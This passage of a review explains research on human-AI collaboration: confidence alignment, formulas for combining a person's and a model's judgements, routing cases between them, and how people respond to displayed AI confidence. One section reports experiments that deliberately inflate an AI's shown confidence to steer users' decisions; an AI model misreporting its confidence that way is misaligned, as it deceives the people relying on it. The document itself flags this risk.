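The main drawback is the amount of data required. Three levels of human confidence with five bins each make 15 groups. With 30 cases in each, the team would need 450 cases with known outcomes, or 90 weeks of records from a doctor who adds five a week. Even then, a frequency of 80% in one group could reflect a true figure from 63% to 90%. Colleagues could pool their records, but only if they use the confidence scale similarly.

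### Whether alignment makes advice more useful

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for reversals like the one in the blood-clot table in 15,063 judgements by 471 Americans. The participants dated paintings, detected sarcasm, recognised cities, and guessed from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They stated their confidence before and after seeing the confidence of a classifier. The city task had almost no reversals, and it was the only one in which people with advice outperformed the classifier alone. The census task had the largest reversal, of about 30 percentage points. Participants raised their confidence whenever the classifier's was higher, even on tasks where this could not be the best policy. But the four tasks differed in many ways besides alignment, and the researchers urge caution about the result.

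Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, varied alignment within one task. They recruited 703 people for a card game, 302 of them to supply data for multicalibration. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI gave each probability for two kinds of pile, one with more red cards than the probability implied and one with fewer by the same amount, so it was calibrated by design.

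The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. One group saw a fair sample. In a second group, the sample's share of red cards tended to be too high when the AI's probability was too low, and vice versa. In a third, the two tended to be too high or too low together. A fourth group saw samples like the third group's, but with a multicalibrated AI.

| Cards shown | Maximum alignment error | AI's measured ECE |
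| --- | --- | --- |
| Fair sample | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Errors opposite to the AI's | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Same errors as the AI's | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Same errors as the AI's, multicalibrated | 0.12 | 0.033 |

When a participant's first guess was not the best one for the pile, advice led to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often in the two well-aligned groups than in the third group. Better calibration cannot explain this difference, because the AI's measured expected calibration error (ECE) was lower in the third group than in either well-aligned group.

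Multicalibration helped much less. It raised the rate of best guesses by about two points both among participants whose first guess had been the best one, where the evidence was strong, and among the others, where it was weak. It removed only part of the misalignment, and the researchers expect finer bins or more data to remove more.

The experiment shows that advice can be calibrated and still help little, but it is weaker evidence that alignment is the reason. Biasing the cards towards the AI's errors also made people's errors resemble the AI's, and overlapping errors would make advice less useful with or without a reversal. The researchers calculated the accuracy of the best rule that never switches from "yes" to "no" as confidence rises. This accuracy barely differed between the groups, but that of people's final guesses differed more. The limit set by the 2023 theorem therefore explains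 little of the 15-point difference.

### Learning a decision rule from experience

Alignment may also make a good decision rule easier to learn. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) proved in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* that under perfect alignment, the best rule has one threshold on the model's confidence for each level of the person's confidence. With four levels of human confidence and ten of model confidence, someone who can assume alignment has to learn only four thresholds, rather than a separate decision for each of the 40 combinations.

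The researchers measured learning by regret, which is the total benefit lost by not using the best rule from the start. Suppose there are H levels of human confidence, B levels of model confidence, and T cases. Without alignment, regret in the worst case grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T). With perfect alignment, regret under their method grows at most in proportion to √(H × T × ln T). This limit does not depend on B, so finer gradations of model confidence don't make the rule harder to learn. The results leave out constants, so they do not show how many cases a team would save.

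The method is simple enough for a team to use on its own records:

1. Group past cases by the person's confidence before advice.
2. Within each group, try every possible threshold on the model's confidence, and calculate how well it would have done on those cases.
3. Use the best threshold for the next case at that level, and repeat the calculation as outcomes arrive.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues replayed the data from the card game and the four earlier tasks in 100 random orders. Their method found the best rule with less regret than learning each combination separately in every card-game group and every task except the census one. None of these datasets was perfectly aligned, but the method only requires the outcome to become more frequent as the model's confidence rises within each level of the person's confidence. This was roughly true everywhere except in the census task, which had a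 reversal of 67 percentage points at the finer confidence levels used in this study. A team should therefore check its own records for large reversals before relying on thresholds.

The learners in these tests were algorithms, and nobody has yet shown that people learn faster under alignment. The method also works only if the outcome becomes known whatever the decision was. A doctor deciding whether to start antibiotics before the laboratory results arrive will find out from those results whether she chose correctly. But a bank that rejects a loan application never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid, so the method doesn't work for lending decisions like this.

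## Combining both judgements or assigning each case to one side

A team that follows whichever judgement is more likely to be right loses the information in the other one. It can keep more of that information by combining the two judgements into one probability. It can also save work by having a program assign each case to the person or the model before the person looks at it.

### Adding log-odds

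The simplest way to merge two probabilities is to add their log-odds. In the first section's example, a doctor's 70% for disease X and a model's 80% against it came to 63% against X, assuming X was as likely as not at the outset. If the model instead gives X an 80% chance, the log-odds are 0.85 + 1.39 = 2.24, which is a probability of 90%.

The 90% is higher than either judge's own figure, and it should be if each has separate reasons for suspecting X. It is too high if they share some of their reasons. Suppose both have seen the same blood test, and someone who knew only the test result would give X a 62% chance (log-odds of 0.49). The sum counts the test twice, so one copy has to come out:

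joint log-odds = person's log-odds + model's log-odds − log-odds given only what both know

This gives 0.85 + 1.39 − 0.49 = 1.75, or 85%. If the model has seen everything the doctor has, the shared evidence alone gives 70%, and the result is the model's 80%. The formula is exact if each judge uses the shared evidence correctly and their remaining evidence is independent given the true diagnosis and the shared evidence.

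The doctor and the model also both know the base rate. If 80% of such patients have X, the model's 80% adds no information about the case, and the joint probability is the doctor's 70%. If only 20% have X, the same two reports imply a joint probability of 97%, because both are so far above the base rate that each must reflect strong evidence.

A team will rarely know exactly how much evidence its members share. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that using a pooling rule outside the conditions it was designed for can substantially worsen both the probabilities and the decisions based on them. It also suggests recording which evidence the sources reuse. A doctor, for example, could note which test results were also given to the model.

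People who combine the judgements in their heads can also count shared information twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* calls this correlation neglect and works out its effects mathematically. If the person and the AI share little information, the advice helps even someone who double-counts. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person less accurate, and only a stronger one makes up for the double counting. With a large overlap, whichever of the two is more accurate alone always does better than the person with advice. In this model, if the AI draws on a fixed pool of sources, the overlap stays about the same as the AI improves.

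### Learning the combination from past cases

A team can fit a formula to its records instead of estimating the overlap by hand. Three published methods do this, each more flexible than the last about what the person reports.

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, need only an answer from the person, without any confidence. Their method has four steps:

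1. Recalibrate the model's probabilities, for example with temperature scaling.
2. Count how often the person gives each answer when each diagnosis is the true one. A table of these rates is called a confusion matrix.
3. For a new case, multiply the model's probability for each diagnosis by the rate at which the person gives her present answer when that diagnosis is true.
4. Divide each product by the total, so that the results add up to 1.

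In symbols, if the person answers i and the model gives diagnosis j the probability m(j),

Pr(j) = Pr(person answers i | j is true) × m(j) / (sum of the same product over all diagnoses).

Suppose the doctor says "pulmonary embolism" and the model prefers pneumonia.

| Diagnosis | Model's probability | How often the doctor says "embolism" when this is true | Product | Combined probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
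| Pneumonia | 60% | 10% | 0.060 | 23% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 25% | 70% | 0.175 | 66% |
| Heart failure | 15% | 20% | 0.030 | 11% |

The doctor's answer is more likely here because she seldom mistakes pneumonia for an embolism. If she made that mistake with 40% of pneumonia patients, pneumonia would be more likely than an embolism, at 54% against 39%.

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of photographs. On small, clear images, people misidentified 4.6%, a neural network 6.1% and the combination 2.9%. On images distorted with noise, the error rates were 10.0%, 11.1% and 6.6%. Ten images with known labels were enough to fit a useful combination. So few were enough for a table of 100 or more rates because the method starts by assuming that the person is equally accurate in every category and about as accurate as the network was in training. This assumption suits naming everyday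 objects. For a doctor with a strong tendency to diagnose one disease, the method would need a longer record before the table reflected that tendency.

The method also assumes that, given the true answer, the person's answer and the model's probabilities are unrelated, so it double-counts any evidence they share. Kerrigan and colleagues found only weak dependence in their image data. They also note that such a formula can still pick the right answer when its assumption fails, even if its probability for that answer is wrong.

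Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, estimate the dependence between human and AI judgements instead of assuming independence. In their model, each judge has a hidden score for every possible label, and the correct label tends to score higher than the others. A correlation, ρ, measures how far the two judges' scores for a label rise and fall together. The model calculates a neural network's scores from its probabilities, and infers a person's scores from the label they chose and whether their confidence was low, medium or high. A sampling algorithm fits the model to images with known labels, and the fitted model then gives each new image a probability for every label.

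The data were 28,997 classifications of distorted photographs by 145 people and the outputs of five neural networks. Steyvers and colleagues also compared versions of the combination with some of the information removed. At the highest noise level, accuracy was 74.8% with all the information, 73.8% without the person's confidence and 70.1% without the network's. The network's confidence probably mattered more because it covered all 16 labels, while the person rated only the label they had chosen. The person's rating was still worth collecting, since it added one percentage point and took only a single word to give.

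Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replace this machinery with a logistic regression. For a question with two options, A and B,

log-odds of A = β₀ + β_H × x_H + β_M × x_M.

Here x_H is the person's confidence, with a plus sign if she chose A and a minus sign if she chose B, and x_M is the model's confidence, signed the same way. The regression fits the three β values to past cases that both have judged. It is a Platt curve with two inputs, and each additional judge adds a term.

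If a team enters confidence as log-odds, simple addition is the special case in which both weights are 1 and β₀ is 0. Overconfidence and shared evidence both tend to lower the weights. With weights of 0.7 for the doctor and 0.8 for the model, the combined log-odds when both favour X are 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.71, or 85% instead of the 90% from simple addition. The regression would need an extra term that multiplies the two confidences to reproduce a reversal like the one in the blood-clot example, where a higher estimate from the model made a clot less likely. Yáñez and colleagues tried such terms on one of their tasks and found no benefit.

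| Method | What the person gives | How it treats shared evidence | Records needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding log-odds | A probability | Counts it twice unless someone subtracts it | Separate records to calibrate each judge |
| Confusion matrix | An answer | Counts it twice | Separate records are enough |
| Bayesian model | An answer and a confidence level | Estimates the correlation | Cases that both have judged |
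| Logistic regression | An answer and a confidence | Adjusts the weights | Cases that both have judged |

For most teams, logistic regression is the best starting point. It was more accurate than the Bayesian model on the neuroscience task described below. It also ran in seconds, whereas the Bayesian model would have taken 12 to 13 days, according to a preprint of the same paper (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024).

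### When the person is less accurate than the model

Yáñez and colleagues tested whether a person could still help a model that was better at the task, starting with the distorted photographs from the earlier study. At the highest noise level, most of the five networks were more accurate than people, yet adding a person improved every team of one or two networks.

Teams with a person did just as well when the researchers kept everyone's answers but removed the confidence. The networks had given high probabilities to nearly everything, so their confidence carried little information.

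The other task, BrainBench, was to predict the findings of neuroscience studies. Judges saw the abstract of a published paper next to a version with altered results and had to pick the original. A group of 171 neuroscientists made 503 judgements on 100 such pairs. Three versions of Llama 2, an open language model from 2023, chose the abstract whose text was more predictable to the model, and the size of the difference in predictability was used as the model's confidence.

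The neuroscientists answered correctly about 70% of the time, slightly less often than the models. Even so, adding a neuroscientist improved every team of one, two or three models. A team of one neuroscientist and one model also did better than a team of two models.

This time, adding a neuroscientist reliably helped only when the confidence values were included. The neuroscientists were right in 63.2% of their low-confidence judgements, 66.5% of their medium-confidence ones and 81.9% of their high-confidence ones.

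The experiment is good evidence that a slightly weaker judge can improve a team, but poor evidence about today's best models. Yáñez and colleagues avoided the strongest models then available, because a person can add little to a much better model, and they chose questions on which the gap between people and models was small.

### Why the errors have to differ

If both judges are well calibrated, a team knows how much to trust each one, but a second judge can only help on cases that the first gets wrong. The table compares the doctor and model from the first section, who judge 70 and 80 of 100 patients correctly, with a second pair (in brackets) who are equally accurate but more often wrong about the same patients.

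| | Model right | Model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor right | 60 (68) | 10 (2) |
| Doctor wrong | 20 (12) | 10 (18) |

The doctor can correct the model's errors on 10 patients in the first team but only 2 in the second, so even perfect choices between their answers would get 90 patients right in the first team and only 82 in the second. But different errors help only if there is some sign of who is right. If nothing distinguishes the 10 patients from the 20, the best policy is to follow the model every time and get 80 right.

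The correlations that Steyvers and colleagues estimated between judges' scores help explain why adding a person to a network can be more useful than adding a second network. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Under their model, two judges who are each right 75% of the time on two-option questions would together be right 83% of the time if their scores were uncorrelated, 79% at a correlation of 0.4, and 77% at 0.7. Most of the possible gain is therefore lost at the correlation found between two networks. Kerrigan and colleagues likewise found that combining two networks often did no better than using the better one.

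Even if a person and a network make different errors, this cannot make up for a large gap in ability. Steyvers and colleagues asked when a person and a network together would beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks, which is a stricter test than beating each member alone. This happened only when the person and the network had fairly similar accuracy. If their scores were uncorrelated, the mixed pair could win with a larger gap in accuracy, but there would still be a limit.

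In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested how well 136 members of the public and four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, could tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. The photographs were of the kind people submit in consumer disputes, such as damaged parcels and spoiled food, and each of the 200 real ones had six AI-generated counterparts. People's errors were largely uncorrelated with the models' errors, but the four models' errors were strongly correlated with one another. People were right 64.8% of the time, and they mistook some real photographs for fakes and some fakes for real photographs. The models never called a real photograph fake, but they missed most of the fakes from the best image generators.

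A team that consults many models should be cautious about treating their agreement as evidence that they are right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two advisers take each side on 95% of questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, this falls to 63%, so near-unanimity becomes common. The advisers are also unanimously wrong more often than they would be if their errors were independent.

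### What happens to calibration in a combination

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that when the doctor and the model are both calibrated, the combined probability keeps the model's calibration but generally loses the doctor's. The formula uses all of the model's probabilities but only one answer from the doctor, who might say "embolism" both when she is 55% sure and when she is 95% sure. If the model's output is the same in both cases, the formula gives them the same probability, which will be too high for one and too low for the other.

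In a simulation, the best possible combination had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 within the groups of cases that the model could distinguish. Within the groups that the person could distinguish, the ECE was 0.09 when the model and the person relied on overlapping information and 0.14 when they relied on independent information. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest collecting several answers from the person, which would gradually reveal how sure she is. Asking for her confidence is easier and should recover part of the loss, though people's confidence also needs correction.

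Shared evidence causes a different problem for the confusion-matrix method. Suppose the model has made the best possible use of everything the doctor can see and gives X an 80% chance. The doctor's opinion then adds nothing, so the probability should stay at 80%. But if she also says X, and her record shows that she is right 70% of the time whether or not the patient has X, the formula raises the probability to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or 90%. The problem gets worse as the model improves, because a better model has already used more of the doctor's evidence.

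Nalisnick and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-16H, the set of distorted photographs shown to both people and the network. They changed the temperature of one network, which altered its calibration but not its answers, and combined each version with people's labels. The most accurate combination used a version with an ECE of 0.22, and the best-calibrated combination used one with an ECE of 0.10. For both accuracy and calibration, at least three better-calibrated versions of the network produced a worse combination.

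The result is hard to reconcile with an experiment by Kerrigan and colleagues, who used the same type of network at the same noise level. Combining human judgements with their calibrated network was more accurate than combining them with a strongly overconfident or strongly underconfident version. With an overconfident network, the combination mostly repeated the network's errors, and with an underconfident one, it mostly repeated the person's. The reason the two studies differ is unclear. Either way, a team should choose the model's temperature by how well the combination does on past cases rather than by the model's own ECE. Logistic regression does something similar automatically, because it fits the weights to the joint result.

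A second experiment varied how much evidence the two sides shared. It used HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images that also records each patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. One network judged the images, and other classifiers stood in for people with access to different information.

| What the simulated person used | Network version that gave the most accurate combination | Network version that gave the best-calibrated combination |
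| --- | --- | --- |
| The same image, judged by the same network | The worst-calibrated | The fifth-best calibrated |
| The image and the patient's details | The third-best calibrated | The third-best calibrated |
| Only the patient's details | The best-calibrated | The best-calibrated |

Better calibration reliably helped only when the simulated person had information that the network lacked. The experiment used classifiers, not clinicians, so it supports the mathematics but doesn't show how much real doctors and models overlap. The lesson for a team is that a well-calibrated model is better paired with a person who has information the model lacks than with one who reads the same file.

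### Routing each case to the person or the model

Combining judgements requires the person to judge every case. Delegation, also called routing or learning to defer, lets her concentrate on the cases where she is most useful. Unlike the switch-point rule, it assigns each case to her or the AI before she has formed an opinion.

If every error is equally bad, the best rule is to send a case to the person when

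Pr(person right | what the router sees) > the model's highest probability for any answer.

To assign a case to a person or a model, a team can compare the probability that the person would be right with the model's confidence, which has to be calibrated. The team can estimate the person's probability by training a classifier on past cases she judged, each labelled by whether she was right. If the classifier predicts that a doctor would be right in 85% of cases like the current one and the model's confidence is 80%, the case goes to the doctor.

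Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the router doesn't need the doctor's exact accuracy, though it must separate the cases on which she is better than the model from those on which she is worse. A router that can't distinguish them will send them all to the same side. They recommend giving the router the model's probabilities, which many existing systems leave out. An expert whose strengths vary in subtle ways requires a more detailed router, and a sufficiently detailed one would contain nearly all of her knowledge.

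Private information limits how well any router can assign cases. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, and 50 of them have a visible sign, such as a swollen leg, that lets the doctor get 95% of them right. She gets 45% of the other 50 right, so her average is 70%. The model gets 75% of each group right. The best router that uses only the records therefore sends all 100 patients to the model and gets 75 right. A router that also used the sign would send the first 50 to the doctor and the rest to the model, and would get 85 right.

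The 10 extra errors are avoidable in principle, but more training on the records won't remove them. They disappear only if the private information never changes which side is better. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore find it more natural to combine the judgements when the person knows a lot that the model does not, because her answer reflects some of that knowledge. They also suggest collecting the missing information only for cases where the router is nearly undecided. For instance, a nurse could check those patients for a swollen leg before the router assigns them.

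The router should also account for the person's time. If an hour of the doctor's attention is worth as much as a five-point gain in accuracy, the router should send her an hour-long case only if she is more accurate than the model by more than five points. If she can take only 20 of the day's 100 cases, she should get the 20 on which her expected advantage is largest. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies the harder situation in which cases arrive one by one, so the downside of sending one to an expert depends on how busy the experts are. The system also learns about the experts only from the cases it sends them, and after a delay. A team in this position can send the person a few randomly chosen cases as well, because the router otherwise gets no data on whether she has improved at the kinds of cases it always gives to the model.

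*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extends routing to include choosing what extra information the expert receives. The same report may help one doctor correct a mistake while another learns nothing new from it, so the best expert for a case can depend on which information is worth buying. The rule picks the expert and information source that together have the lowest expected total of errors and fees.

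### The no-free-lunch theorem

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, proves that no single formula can safely combine two calibrated judges without studying how their judgements relate. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions and fixed rules that turn the judges' calibrated probabilities into one answer. A rule counts as reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate judge, whatever the cases. Every reliable rule always follows one particular judge, with two exceptions: it may do otherwise when another judge is completely certain (exactly 0% or 100%), and it may break ties in a fixed way when the judge it follows is at exactly 50%.

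Sensible rules can, surprisingly, perform worse than the worse of the two judges. The example below covers 340 patients for whom a doctor and a model each estimated the chance of a blood clot.

| Doctor's estimate | Model's estimate | Patients | With a clot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 20% | 30 | 30 |
| 20% | 60% | 30 | 30 |
| 60% | 0% | 20 | 0 |
| 0% | 60% | 20 | 0 |
| 20% | 0% | 120 | 0 |
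| 0% | 20% | 120 | 0 |

The doctor and the model are both perfectly calibrated. The doctor gave 50 patients a 60% chance of having a clot, and 30 of them had one. She gave 150 patients a 20% chance, and 30 of them had one. The same is true of the model. If each diagnoses a clot only in patients given a 60% chance, each gets 290 patients right (85%).

Now suppose the doctor and the model average their estimates. The average is never above 40%, so the rule never diagnoses a clot and is right for only 280 patients (82%). Adding their log-odds or following the more confident judge gives the same answers. All three rules do worse than either the doctor or the model alone. The proof similarly finds estimates on which a rule overrules each judge, then builds a population in which the overruled judge was right.

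A team can avoid this problem by recording both estimates alongside the outcomes. In the table, every patient with one estimate of 60% and one of 20% had a clot, and nobody else did, so a team with this record would diagnose all 340 patients correctly. Each judge's calibration doesn't show how often a clot occurred for each pair of estimates.

The theorem shows only that calibration alone cannot guarantee that combining judgements will succeed. It does not show that combination fails in practice, or how often populations like this one occur. Combination can still succeed when errors are independent or when the method learns from joint records, so the successes of Yáñez and colleagues do not contradict the theorem. The theorem also does not cover questions with more than two options.

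The theorem applies to accuracy but not to every measure of error. Averaging two judges' probabilities never gives a worse Brier score than the worse judge's. In the table, averaging improves the Brier score from 0.106 to 0.081 even though accuracy falls from 85% to 82%. A team that needs good probabilities can therefore average with little risk. For yes-or-no decisions, a team should first check the rule on its own cases, as a later section describes.

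The exception for complete certainty suggests a cautious way to divide the work. One judge decides every case, and the other overrides a decision only when it is an obvious mistake. Confidence of 95% is not enough to justify overriding, because a judge who is right 95% of the time overall may be right far less often when the two disagree.

The models in the study of fake photographs never called any of the 200 real photographs fake, so a court might accept a model's verdict of "fake" and leave the remaining photographs to people. But that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%. If one in 100 submitted photographs were fake and the model caught half of the fakes, a 1.5% false-alarm rate would mean that about three-quarters of the photographs it flagged were genuine.

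## What people do when they are shown the AI's confidence

People shown a model's confidence may ignore it, take it too literally, learn to discount it, or become more confident themselves after seeing it many times. Better calibration therefore doesn't automatically lead to better decisions, and experiments on the question seem to have conflicting results.

### Whether better calibration improves decisions

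The best-known early result favours a badly calibrated display. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people two-option questions about paintings, photographs of cities, sarcastic comments and strangers' incomes. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the AI's advice on the same slider, and could then move their marker. The "AI" advice was really the average response of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074.

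The researchers first modelled how people respond to advice. Their model predicts whether someone will move the marker at all, which happened about half the time, and then how far. They used it to find the distortion that should lead to the best final answers:

log-odds shown = α × log-odds of the AI's confidence + β

The formula applies to the AI's preferred answer. A positive β keeps the displayed confidence above 50%. With β = 1, for example, even the least confident advice would appear at 73%. In a British sample, the distorted display made people's final answers 5.2 percentage points more accurate than the undistorted display did.

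Later experiments point the other way or show no effect. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people identify American cities from photographs. The AI was equally accurate for everyone, but its average confidence was too low, about right or too high, depending on the participant. Its advice raised participants' accuracy by 11.9 points when its confidence was about right, 7.2 points when it was too high and 6.5 when it was too low. People took more of the overconfident AI's wrong advice and rejected more of the underconfident AI's right advice.

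In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with AI advice labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident. The advice improved accuracy by 20 points on puzzles where the label suited the answer and by 2 points on the others.

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* that recalibrating a neural network had almost no effect on how much people trusted it or how closely their actions followed its forecasts. Participants saw the network's forecasts of rain or loan repayment, then rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity or approve the loan.

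| Experiment | AI's accuracy | People's accuracy alone | Change to the AI's confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | 78% to 90% | 64% to 73% | Raised on every question, with the order kept |
| Li and colleagues | 70% | 65% | Average moved from 70% to 60% or 80% |
| Fregosi and colleagues | 50% | About 26% | High on some wrong answers and low on some right ones |
| Nizri and colleagues | About 80% | Not measured | ECE lowered from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans |

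Much of the disagreement arises because studies use "miscalibrated" to mean different things. Vodrahalli and colleagues raised the AI's confidence without changing which answers had higher confidence, so discrimination stayed the same. Fregosi and colleagues called a case miscalibrated if the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, which is closer to a failure of discrimination. Their experiment mainly shows that people follow high-confidence advice and dismiss low-confidence advice, whether or not the advice is right. It did not compare a calibrated AI with a miscalibrated one, because each participant saw both kinds of puzzle in one session. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the 18-point gap.

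Inflated confidence can help when the AI is much better than the person, because people tend to follow such an AI too little. Suppose a person is right on 65% of two-option questions, an AI is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 38 questions out of 100, and the AI is right on 31.5 of those. Following the AI on an extra tenth of the disagreements adds 2.5 right answers. If the AI is right only 70% of the time, the same change adds just 0.5. This fits Vodrahalli and colleagues' simulations, in which the benefit of inflated confidence grew from 0.7 points with a 75%-accurate adviser to 3.1 points with an 85%-accurate one.

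In the city experiment, the AI was barely more accurate than the participants, so they could gain much only by choosing which advice to take. If they started near 65% accuracy, the average for people without AI, the calibrated AI raised them to about 77%, better than either could do alone. The overconfident AI made it harder to choose which advice to take because its confidence ranged from about 65% to 95%, so none of its advice looked weak.

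Participants in these two experiments also received no feedback on individual answers during the decisions that counted, so they could not discover that the confidence was wrong. People who see inflated confidence for months might learn to discount it. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test this, and they say their method is unsuitable for practical use, partly because it can mislead people.

The study of rain and loans measured the correlation between forecasts and actions, which can rise even if the decisions don't improve. The network was also already fairly well calibrated, so recalibration changed the numbers only slightly.

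What did raise the correlation was a correction based on prospect theory, Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people treat risk. In this theory, people act as if a stated probability p were

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

Nizri and colleagues used a value of γ = 0.71 for Americans, at which people act on a stated 90% as if it were 79% and on a stated 10% as if it were 17%. Their display compensated by making the calibrated numbers more extreme, so a calibrated 79% would appear as about 90%. People's actions then followed the forecasts more closely, which supports Vodrahalli and colleagues' idea that people underreact to probabilities but does not show that the actions were better.

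These results support showing calibrated confidence when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. If the AI is much more accurate, inflating its confidence may improve the average result, but a team could get the same benefit without misreporting its confidence by assigning more cases to the AI.

### Learning to correct the AI's figure

Calibration matters less if people can learn an AI's bias from experience, and *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) showed that they can under favourable conditions. In each of 50 trials, 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw which colour an AI judged most common and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The colours were equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only clue.

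Each participant saw one of four AIs, each of which was right half the time. The second column shows the confidence above which it was best to believe the AI.

| AI | Best cut-off | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 50%, believing the AI only below it | 42% | 69% |

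At first, participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end they accepted 19%.

Li and Steyvers explain this learning with a model that has two changing quantities. Baseline trust, b, is how far a person believes the AI regardless of its confidence. Sensitivity, w, is how much the person's belief changes when the AI's confidence changes. The model repeats four steps:

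1. The person sees the AI's confidence, c, and translates it into a perceived chance, v, that the AI is right: log-odds(v) = b + w × log-odds(c).
2. The person judges the AI to be right with probability v.
3. Feedback shows whether the AI was right (g = 1) or wrong (g = 0). The surprise is g − v.
4. The person adjusts both quantities. Baseline trust changes by (learning rate for b) × surprise, and sensitivity changes by (learning rate for w) × surprise × log-odds(c).

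The first step uses the same linear function as Platt scaling, so in this model people mentally fit a correction to the AI's confidence, one case at a time. Each person has separate learning rates for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong.

The average participant started with a trust (b) of 0.60 and a sensitivity (w) of 0.69. An AI confidence of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, so this participant would give the AI an 83% chance of being right. If the AI was then wrong, the surprise would be −0.83. With the learning rates estimated for errors by the overconfident AI (0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity), b would fall to 0.22 and w to 0.63. The next time the AI reported 80%, the participant would give it a 75% chance of being right.

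Over 50 trials with the overconfident AI, baseline trust fell to −1.9 and sensitivity rose to about 2.8. By then, when the AI reported 60% confidence, the typical participant thought there was about a 32% chance that it was right.

The reversed scale was much harder to learn. Of the participants who saw it, 44% were still at most 60% accurate in the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% for each of the other AIs. Learners and non-learners both began by assuming that higher confidence meant a better answer. The learners reversed this assumption and ended with a sensitivity of −2.15. The non-learners ended near zero, so they had stopped using the AI's confidence but had not learned to reverse it. A team should not expect its members to work out for themselves that a signal is reversed, as high token probabilities were in one of the reasoning models described earlier.

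The experiment made learning unusually easy. The AI's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.998, far above the figures for most language models in earlier sections. The AI was also right only half the time, so participants saw plenty of errors, whereas a 95%-accurate model would make only two or three in 50 cases. Feedback came within seconds, but a doctor might need ten weeks to see 50 suitable cases and might learn the outcomes much later or not at all. Participants also had no judgement of their own to weigh against the AI's. Nobody tested whether their learning lasted.

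The bias is hard to notice without feedback. In the city experiment, participants first practised on ten photographs without learning the right answers. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident AI then recognised the bias. Most thought the AI's confidence was appropriate.

Li and colleagues ran a second experiment with another 126 people. They described the AI's bias before the practice round and gave feedback on each answer. About three-quarters of participants now recognised the AI's overconfidence or underconfidence. But advice improved their accuracy by only 8.0 points with the overconfident AI and 7.0 with the underconfident one, about the same as without the warning. People with the overconfident AI followed less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice. They had lost trust in its answers as well as in its confidence,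 although the AI was still right 70% of the time.

The warning said that the confidence was wrong but didn't explain how to correct it. Its example may have made the problem seem worse than it was, because it described an AI that was right 70% of the time at 90% confidence, a gap twice as large as the real one. Ten practice answers were also too few to reveal the true gap. Correcting the number before people see it is safer than warning them that it is wrong.

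### Wording and length

Chatbots usually show no confidence figure, so people judge an answer by how it sounds. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information is lost this way. Participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities and did not show to participants.

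| Model and questions | AUROC of internal confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people who read the explanations did little better than chance. They also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The answers they gave to those questions after reading a model's answer were about as accurate as the model's, at 51% against 52% for GPT-3.5 and 45% against 47% for PaLM2. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and experts might notice more errors. The models are also old, so the size of the gap may differ today.

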